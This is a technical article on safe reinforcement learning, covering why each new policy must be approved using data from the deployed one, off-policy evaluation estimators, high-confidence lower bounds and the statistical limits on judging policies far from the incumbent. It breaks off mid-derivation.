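# Learning Under a Deployed Safe Policy: Limits on Exploration and on the Speed of Improvement

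## Why must the data for the next policy come from the policy already in use?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It also has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out whether they are better than they seem. A bad exploratory move in a video game loses some points, but elsewhere it can do much more harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that flies into the ground. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to continue learning while keeping such harm within limits.

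The operator of a system in use has a policy that experience has shown to be acceptable and wants a better one, perhaps because users and conditions have changed. Training a better policy takes data, but whichever policy gathers the data acts on real users, patients or machines, and the operator does not want an untested policy to do that.

### One decision, or a sequence of them

The simplest model of the problem is the bandit. In each round, a learner picks one action from a fixed list and sees the reward for that action but not what the others would have earned. For example, when a user opens a music app, the service recommends one song, and the reward is 1 if the user listens and 0 if not. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies a large version of this problem, in which the choice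 of song may also depend on context, such as the user's demographic details.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The incumbent π0 is the policy now in use, which the operator accepts as safe. Suppose a music service has three songs, and the incumbent recommends song A 80% of the time and song B 20% of the time. It never recommends song C, which came out last week. According to long records, users listen to A 50% of the time it is recommended and to B 40% of the time. The incumbent's value is its expected reward per recommendation, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48.

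A training run produces a candidate, a new policy that nobody has approved yet, which splits its recommendations evenly between A and C. Its value is 0.25 + 0.5c, where c is the unknown rate at which users listen to C. Since c could be anything from 0 to 1, the candidate's value could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and it beats the incumbent only if c is above 0.46. Another million records from the incumbent would not narrow that range, because the incumbent never recommends C. The operator could guess c from the song's genre and singer, but Kiyohara and colleagues warn that such model-based estimates are likely to be unreliable for new items.

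Many systems make a series of decisions in which each affects the next. The usual model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode. A policy now gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward over the episode. In the music service, an episode might be an evening's listening and the state might be the songs so far. A bad third song can make the user leave before the fourth. An untried action is harder to judge here than in the bandit because it can lead to states that appear nowhere in the records.

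### The cycle of deployment and approval

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a full procedure for replacing one policy with another, and most later work follows its outline. The operator first deploys the incumbent policy for a fixed period and records its actions and the rewards that followed. A fifth of the records go into a training set and the rest into a test set. The algorithm uses the training set to produce exactly one candidate policy. It then runs a safety test, which uses only the test set and reweights those records to resemble the candidate's behaviour. The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's value that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ. If the bound meets the required level, the candidate may replace the incumbent. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the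 incumbent stays. The next deployment then adds to the records.

Restricting the test to one candidate matters because a test with error probability δ, applied to two candidates on the same data, can approve a bad one with probability up to 2δ, and training involves far more than two. Setting aside fresh data for a single test avoids this problem. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits its data the same way and uses the baseline policy wherever the learned policy abstains.

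A failed test is weak evidence that the candidate is bad, because often there were too few records. On mountain car, a standard simulated control task, the strictest of the three tests that Thomas and colleagues tried in 2015 never approved a change from 50 recorded episodes, but it did from 900.

Commercial systems now run a similar cycle several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop of about five hours at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current coding model, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for significant regressions on a set of benchmarks, and releases it. This check comes with no error probability δ, and it measures performance on benchmarks instead of estimating it from users' records.

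Some learning methods need data from the new policy itself. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit with a policy gradient method, which makes actions with high reward more probable. In the form they use, the method is valid only for actions sampled from the policy being trained. They must therefore release the new version to users after each update, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Such frequent releases are acceptable partly because a bad suggestion does little more than distract a programmer.

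### Why a candidate cannot gather the evidence for its own approval

Where mistakes do more harm, a candidate policy must pass a safety test before the operator can deploy it. Running the candidate in the world to gather data already counts as deploying it, so a candidate that has not passed the test cannot gather the data that would show it to be safe.

The argument has four premises: only approved policies may act in the world, approval requires evidence about how the candidate would perform there, evidence about an action comes only from taking it there, and an untried action may be bad enough to breach the safety requirement. If all four hold, a candidate that relies on untried actions can never win approval, however good it is. The data for the next policy must therefore come from the policy already in use, or from departures that can win approval on what the operator already knows.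 *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states nearly the same restriction: when safety must hold in every round, the learner may explore only with policies that are safe with high probability. New measurements can enlarge that set of policies, because data from a safe policy may show that a neighbouring policy is safe too.

Kiyohara and colleagues observed this restriction in an experiment with a simulated recommender built from a database of film ratings. The incumbent policy could recommend 800 films but not another 200, and the learner was given 500,000 records. Existing methods that encouraged new recommendations sometimes did far worse than the incumbent. When the learner had to produce a policy whose lower bound on reward stayed above 95% of the incumbent's reward, it almost always succeeded, but it hardly ever recommended a new film.

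*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the dilemma with Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a little from each click on its landing page. Its manager suspects that a bandit algorithm could find a more profitable page. But Zonlex cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point, and bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data. The manager sees a "chicken-and-egg problem". Zonlex could confine the trial to 10% of its traffic, but if the two best pages earn nearly the same, finding the better one may take too long. Or it could keep the old page until it has built up a reserve that covers any later loss within its five-year plan, but it would learn nothing about the alternatives in the meantime.

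Zonlex's small trial relies on the assumption that an untried action can do only limited harm. The music service can assume the same, because one bad recommendation loses at most one listen. Suppose its operator will accept a loss of 10%, so that the value must stay at or above 0.432. Moving 5% of all recommendations from A to C leaves a value of at least 0.455 even if nobody ever listens to C, so the operator can approve that policy while knowing nothing about the song. The operator could move up to 9.6% of all recommendations from A to C in this way. The assumption fails for a helicopter that might crash, since a trial on 5% of flights still puts those flights at risk.

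Physical systems sometimes allow another kind of small trial, in which the learner explores only where it can still be rescued. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a quadcopter that explores freely when it is far enough from the ground for a human or another policy to save it, and a learner that may dive as long as a trusted policy can still pull out of the dive. A human could also check each doubtful action in advance, but the learner may need to take too many such actions, or take them too quickly, for anyone to judge them.

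A simulator relaxes a different premise, that evidence about an action comes only from taking it in the world. How far it does so depends on its accuracy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. People are especially hard to simulate. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer on which Composer runs its commands than the person who directs it, and in a recommender the person is nearly the whole environment.

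Existing records help only with actions that a person or policy has already taken. They may come from human experts, whose demonstrations can supply a first baseline policy, or from policies that ran earlier. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use data from other policies to bound a new policy's performance, since running a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. Their method provides no information about song C until some policy has recommended it.

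### Three meanings of "safe"

How tight the circle is depends on what the operator requires, and the literature uses the word "safe" for at least three different requirements.

One limit on exploration is a performance floor. Wu and colleagues require that after every round t the learner's total expected reward be at least (1 − α) · μ0 · t, where μ0 is the incumbent's expected reward per round and α is the allowed loss, 0.1 for Zonlex. Because the floor applies to the running total, a surplus from earlier rounds can offset later experiments that fall below it. With the music service's floor of 0.432 per round, each round with the incumbent adds 0.048 to the surplus and each round with a policy worth 0.40 uses up 0.032, so two rounds with the incumbent offset three with the weaker policy. Thomas and colleagues apply the floor to each policy separately, as does *Diverse Exploration for Fast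 and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018). Under that rule the service can't run a policy worth 0.40, however much reward it has already earned.

Another requirement limits violations of a constraint that is separate from reward. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers medical questions, where the reward is the helpfulness of the answer and a violation is a false claim. The expected rate of violations must stay below a risk limit that the user chooses. A reward floor would not ensure this, since a false answer may still please the reader. In a Markov decision process, the limit usually applies to the expected total of violations over an episode, and Wachi and colleagues list this among the most popular formulations.

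The strictest requirement is that the system never enter a forbidden state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, address states with no way back, such as a crashed helicopter. Much of the earlier theory of exploration assumed that a learner could get from any state to any other and so eventually recover from any mistake, but most physical systems would break first. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the learner be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability whenever the operator calls it back. They do not require certainty, because a very unlikely run of events can nearly always break the system, so requiring certainty would forbid almost everything. They also require a single return policy that works given what the learner knows. If the way home is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, and the learner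 cannot tell which world it is in, the trip is not safe even though a route exists in both.

A limit on the expected number of time steps spent in forbidden states can replace a limit on the probability of entering one, but it is stricter. It works because the probability of at least one entry in an episode is never greater than that expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function built on this relation for humanoid and aerial robots, and shows that the two constraints are not equivalent. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone and staying there for ten steps meets a 1% limit on the probability of entry, but its expected number of steps in the zone is 0.1, ten times a limit of 0.01.

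### On average, or with high probability

A safety test uses a finite sample, so different data might have led it to approve a different policy. With a high-probability guarantee, the test has at most a probability δ, over the possible data sets, of approving a policy that violates the safety requirement. An average guarantee instead limits the expected number of violations, averaged over both the possible data sets and the policy's later use.

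Meeting a risk limit on average does not imply meeting it with high probability, or the reverse. For example, with a risk limit of 5%, a procedure might pick a policy with no violations for nine data sets in ten and a policy that violates half the time for the tenth. Its average violation rate is exactly 5%, but it fails a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% because one data set in ten leads to a policy far over the limit. Another procedure might pick a policy exactly at the limit for 95% of data sets and one that violates every time for the other 5%. It satisfies the high-probability guarantee, but its average violation rate is 9.75%.

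Prinster and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds on average. They consider this kind of guarantee natural for deciding whether to release a policy to a whole population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case. Methods with high-probability guarantees tend to be more cautious. When Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers, their method kept at least as large a share of the true claims as a competing high-probability method, and often a much larger share.

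Wu and colleagues turn a high-probability performance floor into one that holds on average by running their algorithm with a slightly smaller allowed loss, (α − δ)/(1 − δ). The floor with allowed loss α then holds on average, even if the learner earns nothing when the high-probability guarantee fails. For α = 10% and δ = 1%, the smaller allowed loss is about 9.1%.

In the cycle of Thomas and colleagues, δ limits the chance of a bad approval in one round, and the operator takes that risk again in every round. Their 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad approval in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. For δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer limits the risk, though he adds that the true probability may be lower. The bound also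 assumes that rewards and users' behaviour follow the same probabilities after approval as before it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate where this assumption fails, and note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for that reason.

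## What can the current policy's data show about a different policy?

A safety test has to judge a candidate policy by off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy gathered. The basic tool is the importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking a recorded action divided by the incumbent's.

### Reweighting the records

Start with a single decision, and write r(a) for the expected reward of action a. The candidate's value is the sum of π(a) · r(a) over all actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by π0(a) changes nothing, so

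Σ π(a) · r(a) = Σ π0(a) · [π(a) / π0(a)] · r(a).

The right-hand side is an average over the incumbent's actions, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight w. The operator can therefore estimate the candidate's value by multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and averaging the results. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many data sets approaches the candidate's true value. If the policies depend on a context x, the weight becomes π(a | x) / π0(a | x), and the same derivation holds within each context.

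Suppose the music service considers a candidate policy that recommends songs A and B half the time each. The incumbent recommends A 80% of the time, so each record of A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each record of B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. With enough records, the weighted average approaches 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, which is the candidate's average reward.

The weights depend only on the two policies, so the operator needs a log of the current policy's probabilities but doesn't need to know why users listen. Prinster and colleagues apply the same identity to constraint violations instead of rewards to estimate how often a candidate policy would break a rule. Like the safety test, the derivation assumes that the environment does not change after the recorded period.

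The weighted estimate also assumes that the candidate policy does not depend on the records being averaged, as Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an incumbent picks one of two songs at random for each of many users, and each user listens with probability 0.5, whichever song is picked. A training run could produce a candidate that repeats every recommendation a user listened to and switches every one a user did not. The candidate's true value is 0.5, but its weighted estimate on those same records is about 1, because each song that was listened to has weight 2 and each song that was not has weight 0.

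### Actions that the incumbent never takes

The derivation fails where π0(a) is zero and π(a) is not. It therefore needs the support condition, which requires the incumbent, in every situation, to give a probability above zero to every action the candidate might take there. Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) describes a finite ratio as the necessary condition for all methods based on it.

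No estimator can avoid the condition without further assumptions. Two worlds could differ only in song C, which users always play in the first and never play in the second. The incumbent's records follow the same distribution in both, but the candidate that splits its recommendations between A and C is worth 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An estimate of 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 in both worlds, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

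For this candidate the weighted average approaches 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as if nobody would ever play C. In an appendix to *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues prove that if rewards cannot be negative, missing actions can make the expected weighted average lower than the candidate's true value but not higher. A lower bound computed from that average therefore remains valid without the support condition. This keeps the test safe, but it gives a candidate no credit for actions the current policy never tries. The cautious recommender of Kiyohara and colleagues, which hardly ever showed a new film, had to satisfy a bound of this type.

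A candidate policy can look safer than it is if it relies on actions the current policy never tried, because those actions add nothing to the weighted count of violations. To enforce a risk limit, the operator must either meet the support condition, by restricting the candidate to actions the current policy sometimes takes in the same situation, or assume that every action outside the support causes a violation.

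A deterministic incumbent, which always takes the same action in the same situation, is the extreme case. Its records show its own value but nothing about any alternative. Actions that the incumbent takes very rarely cause nearly the same problem. If it takes an action 0.1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 records contain no instance of that action, and the two worlds again look identical. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) uses the probability of such a gap to derive a lower limit on the error of any estimator for one-step problems. For a candidate that always takes the action, with rewards between 0 and 1, the two-worlds argument gives a worst-case mean squared error of at least 0.37 / 4, or about 0.09, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3.

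### The price of rare actions

Rare actions are hard to evaluate even when the support condition is met and there are plenty of records. Suppose an incumbent policy takes a certain action 1% of the time and a candidate policy always takes it. The action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Each record of this action has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, and every other record has a weight of 0. A weighted reward is therefore 100 with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.5, which matches the candidate's true mean reward, but its variance is 100² × 0.005 − 0.5² = 49.75. The standard error of an average over n records is the square root of the variance divided by n, so a standard error of 0.05 requires 49.75 / 0.05² = 19,900 records. If the records came from running the candidate itself, the variance would be 0.25 and 100 records would be enough.

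Those 19,900 records contain about 199 instances of the action, twice as many as the candidate would need. The extra records are needed because the number of instances varies by chance, while the estimate always divides by the total number of records. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead. Here that means averaging the reward over the records in which the incumbent took the action, which cuts the requirement to about 10,000 records. Jiang and Li describe this version as biased but consistent, meaning that the bias disappears as data accumulate. The requirement is still 100 times the candidate's because the incumbent takes the action only once in a hundred decisions.

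### Sequences multiply the weights

Over an episode of H decisions, the probability of a particular record is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. The weight of an episode is therefore

w = [π(a1 | s1) / π0(a1 | s1)] × … × [π(aH | sH) / π0(aH | sH)].

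Because of the cancellation, the operator does not need to know how the environment works. But the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the candidate is deterministic and the incumbent takes the candidate's action with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps. An episode matches the candidate at every step with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Such an episode has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of 0.

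If an episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0, with equal probability under the candidate, the weighted reward has a variance of about 524,000. A standard error of 0.05 would take about 210 million episodes, compared with 100 if the candidate itself were run. With 100,000 episodes, there is a 91% chance that none matches the candidate's actions, and the estimate is then exactly zero. The estimator is still unbiased, because huge overestimates on a few data sets balance the zeros on most of them, but this doesn't help an operator who has only one data set.

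A per-step version of the estimate reduces the problem when rewards arrive along the way. It weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, so a reward at step 3 gets a weight of at most 8. The weight of a reward at the end doesn't change. Jiang and Li report that even the per-step version has a variance that easily grows exponentially with the horizon.

How much the incumbent's data can show about a candidate policy depends on how often the two agree. If the incumbent takes the candidate's action with probability 0.95 at each of the 20 steps, 36% of episodes match throughout, each matching episode gets a weight of 2.8, and about 460 episodes are enough. The data can therefore show a good deal about policies similar to the incumbent, which is why the size of each change matters when an operator approves policies.

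### A lower bound from weighted records

A safety test needs a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and weighted records can supply one. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound by subtracting b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from the average of n weighted rewards, where b is the largest possible weighted reward. When episodes are long, b is enormous, even if no weighted reward in the records comes close to it.

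Thomas and colleagues avoid this by clipping. They rescale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the episode's weight, and replace any result above a threshold c by c itself. Write Y for the clipped values, Ȳ for their average and s² for their sample variance. With one threshold for all episodes, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of π ≥ Ȳ − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² · ln(2/δ) / n).

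The average Ȳ is a cautious starting point, because clipping a quantity can only lower its expected value. The term with c is a penalty for range, because the sample may have missed rare values as large as c. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The square-root term is a penalty for the observed spread and shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. A smaller δ makes both penalties larger, but only logarithmically. The threshold c affects only the calculation, not the candidate.

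A high threshold c increases the range penalty, while a low one discards real reward. The theorem also requires that c not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a twentieth of the records to predict which threshold will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest.

In the example of the rare action, no weighted reward exceeds 100, so clipping at c = 100 changes none of them. Suppose the average over 19,900 records is 0.5. For δ = 5%, the range penalty is 0.043 and the spread penalty is 0.136, which leaves a lower bound of 0.32. Raising the bound to 0.48 takes about a million records. Proving that a policy is good enough can require far more data than estimating its value with reasonable accuracy.

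Thomas and colleagues tested the clipped bound in 2015 on a simplified mountain car task with 20 decisions per episode. Over 100,000 episodes, the weighted reward averaged 0.191. The largest value in the sample was about 316, but the largest possible value was above a billion. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, although the true value cannot be negative. A bound that uses the sample variance without clipping gave −129,703, and one that depends on the largest observed value gave 0.055. The clipped bound was 0.154, with the best clipping threshold at around 100.

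Their other test used a simulator of online advertising that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. The incumbent averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode of 20 decisions and the candidate about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million of the incumbent's episodes, the 95% lower bound on the candidate's average was 0.077, barely above the incumbent's. With 5 million, it was 0.0803, which confirmed an improvement of 5%. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital or a robotics laboratory cannot. The bound is still used where data are plentiful and each episode is one decision. Kiyohara and colleagues, for example, built the safety constraint of their 2025 recommender on the bound's one-step form.

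Researchers with less data turned to approximate bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that exact bounds from importance sampling need too much data for fields such as robotics. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing records with replacement, recomputes the estimate each time, and takes a lower bound from the spread of the results. It gives tighter bounds, but its true error rate can exceed δ. It also fails if the records contain no matching episode, since resampling cannot create one.

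### What other estimators gain, and what they assume

Importance weighting has high variance because it makes no assumption about how the environment behaves from one state to the next. Other estimators reduce the variance by adding assumptions.

A model-based estimator fits a model of the rewards and next-state probabilities to the records, then computes the candidate's value in that model. It does not multiply weights, so its variance is low. It can also produce a value for an action outside the support, such as song C, but that value is only as accurate as the model. Jiang and Li object that it is in general impossible to estimate from the data how far the chosen type of model is from the truth, so the operator cannot tell how large the bias is.

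A doubly robust estimator uses a model for a first guess and importance weights to correct it. For one decision, the estimate from each record is

V̂ + w · (r − r̂(a)),

where r̂(a) is the reward that the model predicts for the recorded action and V̂ is the value that it predicts for the candidate. If the support condition holds and the incumbent's probabilities are known, the correction cancels the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A good model makes the corrections small. In the example of the rare action, the variance becomes 25 + 99e², where e is the error in the predicted reward. With no model the prediction is 0, e is 0.5, and the variance is the old 49.75. A perfect model lowers it to 25 and the requirement to 10,000 records. The remaining 25 comes from the randomness of the reward itself, which no prediction of its mean can remove.

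Bad predictions can also make the estimate worse. A model that predicted a reward of 1.5 in this example would raise the variance to 124. Kallus and Uehara (2019) note in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that doubly robust estimates can be worse than plain importance sampling when the value model is wrong, and they construct alternatives that avoid this.

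For sequences, Jiang and Li apply the correction at every step, replacing the immediate reward with the predicted total of future rewards. In their mountain car experiments, a safety check based on this doubly robust estimator accepted candidate policies further from the current policy than a check based on importance sampling did, and so achieved larger improvements. When they repeated the experiment with candidates deliberately trained to perform badly, the doubly robust check was at least as safe with 5,000 episodes at the same confidence setting. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method and reported mean squared errors that were often orders of magnitude lower.

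Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, compared the approaches as tests for deployment, again on mountain car. A partly trained policy that acted at random 30% of the time supplied 300 episodes per round for up to ten rounds. Two of the three training methods produced policies better than this one. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, while a model-based and a doubly robust estimator both did, in one case by the fourth round. All three estimators used bootstrap bounds, so the 95% confidence was only approximate. Mountain car also favours model-based estimation, because its state is just a position and a velocity and its dynamics are deterministic.

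State-distribution estimators avoid the product of weights. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights each recorded step by how much more often the candidate would visit that state than the current policy does, multiplied by the ratio for the action taken there. Earlier actions need no weights of their own because the frequency of visits already reflects them. In the 20-step example, if earlier actions have no influence on the last state, both policies reach it equally often. A matching last action then has a weight of 2 instead of a million, and the estimate needs 300 episodes instead of 210 million.

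This relies on the Markov assumption, that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) finds that, under this assumption, the smallest achievable error generally grows only polynomially with the horizon. However, the visit frequencies are unknown and must be estimated from the same records. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) presents a method that combines these estimates with learned value functions and can work from a single long run.

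The gain disappears if the state has to contain the whole history. If a patient's response on day 20 depends on every earlier dose, two patients are in the same state only if they have received the same 19 doses. The ratio of visits then equals the original product of weights.

### What no estimator can avoid

Jiang and Li make this precise with a Cramér–Rao bound, a classical lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. They assume as little as possible: the state is the full history, and the only reward comes at the end. The variance per episode of any unbiased estimator is then at least

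Σ E[ρ² · Var(V)], summed over the steps.

Here ρ is the product of the weights before a given step, and Var(V) is the variance in the candidate's future value caused by the environment's random response at that step. Chance events that follow a long series of unusual actions therefore take the most data to learn about. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect value model reaches this limit exactly, so improving on it requires more knowledge of the environment.

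In the 20-step example, where the only randomness in the environment is the final reward, the limit is 2²⁰ × 0.25, or about 262,000. The best unbiased estimator would still need 105 million episodes, half as many as importance sampling needs. Jiang and Li show that if different histories can lead to the same state, the ratio of visits replaces ρ in the limit. State-distribution estimators are designed to obtain this saving.

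Their theorem does not cover biased estimators. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that estimation can remain difficult for any algorithm, even with a good set of features, the numerical descriptions from which a model predicts value. The proof assumes that every policy's value is exactly a linear function of d features and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary linear regression needs only a modest number of records when there is a single decision, but with H decisions every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value within a constant error.

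The construction amplifies a tiny signal. Each step has k = d/2 ordinary states that appear in the data and one special state that never does. The features of the special state are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √k, so linearity makes its value √k times theirs. One of the actions leads from any state to the special state of the next step. An ordinary state at one step therefore has the same value as the special state at the next, and the factor √k applies again at every step back to the start.

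The only informative data are rewards of +1 or −1 in the ordinary states of the last step. The policy's value is 0 if the two rewards are equally likely and 1 if their average is k^(−H/2). Distinguishing these cases requires on the order of k^H observations. With 20 features and 10 steps, the averages differ by 0.00001, and distinguishing them requires around 10 billion observations.

The linear assumption does fill the gap in the support here, since infinitely many records would fix the value of the unvisited states, but it multiplies every error in the data. Any value model that extrapolates over many steps could have the same problem, though the construction is a worst case and real features may behave better. The data in the main theorem do not come from running one policy, but Wang and colleagues give another construction in which they do, and where only the evaluated policy needs to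 have a linear value. The number of records needed still grows exponentially with the horizon. That result cannot cover every policy, because the incumbent's value can always be estimated from its own records.

Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that limit how errors compound. The first is that the candidate policy is close to the incumbent. Their error bound for step-by-step regression contains a product of H factors, each of which measures how much further the candidate's next states and actions extend beyond the data. With twenty factors, the product is about 6.7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2. The second is a stronger condition on the features, called completeness, which requires that for any linear guess at the next step's values, the immediate reward plus the expected guess is also linear in the features. Errors then no longer compound, but the condition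 depends on how the environment moves between states, which is hard to verify from limited data. Work on weakening it continues, for example in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026).

The decisive states in these constructions are missing from the data, so better coverage might help. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage by C, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the candidate reaches a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. When there are few states, C determines how much data is needed. If the candidate's value depends on one state whose reward might be +1 or −1, the data must include that state at least once, which takes at least C records on average.

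With many states, good coverage is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct problems in which the number of records needed grows exponentially with the horizon, even though C grows only polynomially, the records are complete episodes from one policy, and a small known set of functions contains the candidate's true value function. The difficulty comes from states that lead to different next states but are assigned the same value by every function in the set. In a large state space each of them appears at most once in the data, so the estimator can do no better than treat them as one state, and the merged problem can have far worse coverage than the original.

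Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, found assumptions that do suffice. The records must be complete episodes of H steps from a known incumbent, the value of every policy must be linear in d known features, and the incumbent must reach every state and action at least 1/C as often as any other policy would. The number of episodes sufficient for a permitted error of ε is then of order C⁵H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for C = 2, H = 20, d = 10 and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 20, the formula gives about 40 trillion episodes. The proof guarantees that this many is enough, but the true requirement may be much lower.

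The coverage condition is especially hard to meet when the incumbent was chosen for its safety, because the condition applies to everything that any policy could reach, including the dangerous states that the incumbent avoids. If there is even one of these states that it never enters, C is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

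## How far may the next policy move from the current one?

An operator can choose how far the next candidate policy departs from the current one, but cannot change which actions past policies tried. A small departure keeps the importance weights low, so judging the candidate takes fewer records, but it also limits how much the candidate can gain.

### Choosing the candidate to test

Thomas and colleagues test a single candidate policy in each round, so the choice of candidate matters a lot. For every policy it considers, their 2015 algorithm uses the training records to predict the policy's value and the lower bound that the safety test would later compute from the test records. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted value. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

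When training records are scarce, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those records by luck and then fails the test. The algorithm can therefore restrict the search to mixtures λπ + (1 − λ)π0, where π is any policy, π0 is the current policy, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the largest permitted step. If the current policy takes an action 40% of the time and λ is 0.5, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. To choose λ, the algorithm repeatedly sets aside part of the training records, searches on the rest and checks the result on the part set aside. On mountain car, the strictest test needed 900 episodes of data to approve a change without this restriction and 400 with it.

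Testing many candidates on the same records and keeping the best one would bias the choice. Suppose 100 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and their estimates have independent errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5 standard errors. Using the same records makes the errors related, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. Prinster and colleagues call this bias the "optimizer's curse" and point out that it persists even when each estimate is unbiased.

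A Bonferroni correction divides δ among a few candidates so that they can all be tested on the same records. With five candidates and a total δ of 5%, each must pass at 1%. If the estimates are roughly normal, the same margin takes twice as many records as a single test would. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a search over the parameters of a neural network compares too many policies to count.

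Thomas and colleagues repeat their procedure in an algorithm called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first holds only the incumbent. In each round it deploys the policy on the list with the highest predicted value, adds the new records to the training and test sets, and searches for another candidate. If a candidate passes the test and looks better than every policy on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and discards the old test records.

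In the experiments, the required level stayed at the estimated value of the first deployed policy. A later policy could therefore be worse than the one it replaced and still pass the test, as long as it was no worse than the first. The operator can raise the level after each approval, but this makes the next test harder to pass.

A variant called Daedalus2 keeps the old test records, so the test has more data in every round. This breaks the separation between search and test, because those records have already influenced which policy gathered the later data. Wrong approvals were still rare in experiments, with a rate below 0.6% on mountain car, where δ allowed 5%, and zero on a small grid world and an advertising task. With 200 mountain car episodes and an approximate test, Daedalus2 reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single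 round. Its later rounds collected data from better policies, and those data gave tighter bounds on even better ones.

### How many records a step needs

For single decisions, a short derivation links the size of the step to the amount of data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no importance weight exceeds β. Under the incumbent the weights average 1, and since w² is never more than βw, the mean squared weight is at most β. The variance of a weighted reward is then also at most β. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the candidate's value is with probability at least 1 − δ no lower than the weighted average minus

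√(2β · ln(1/δ) / n),

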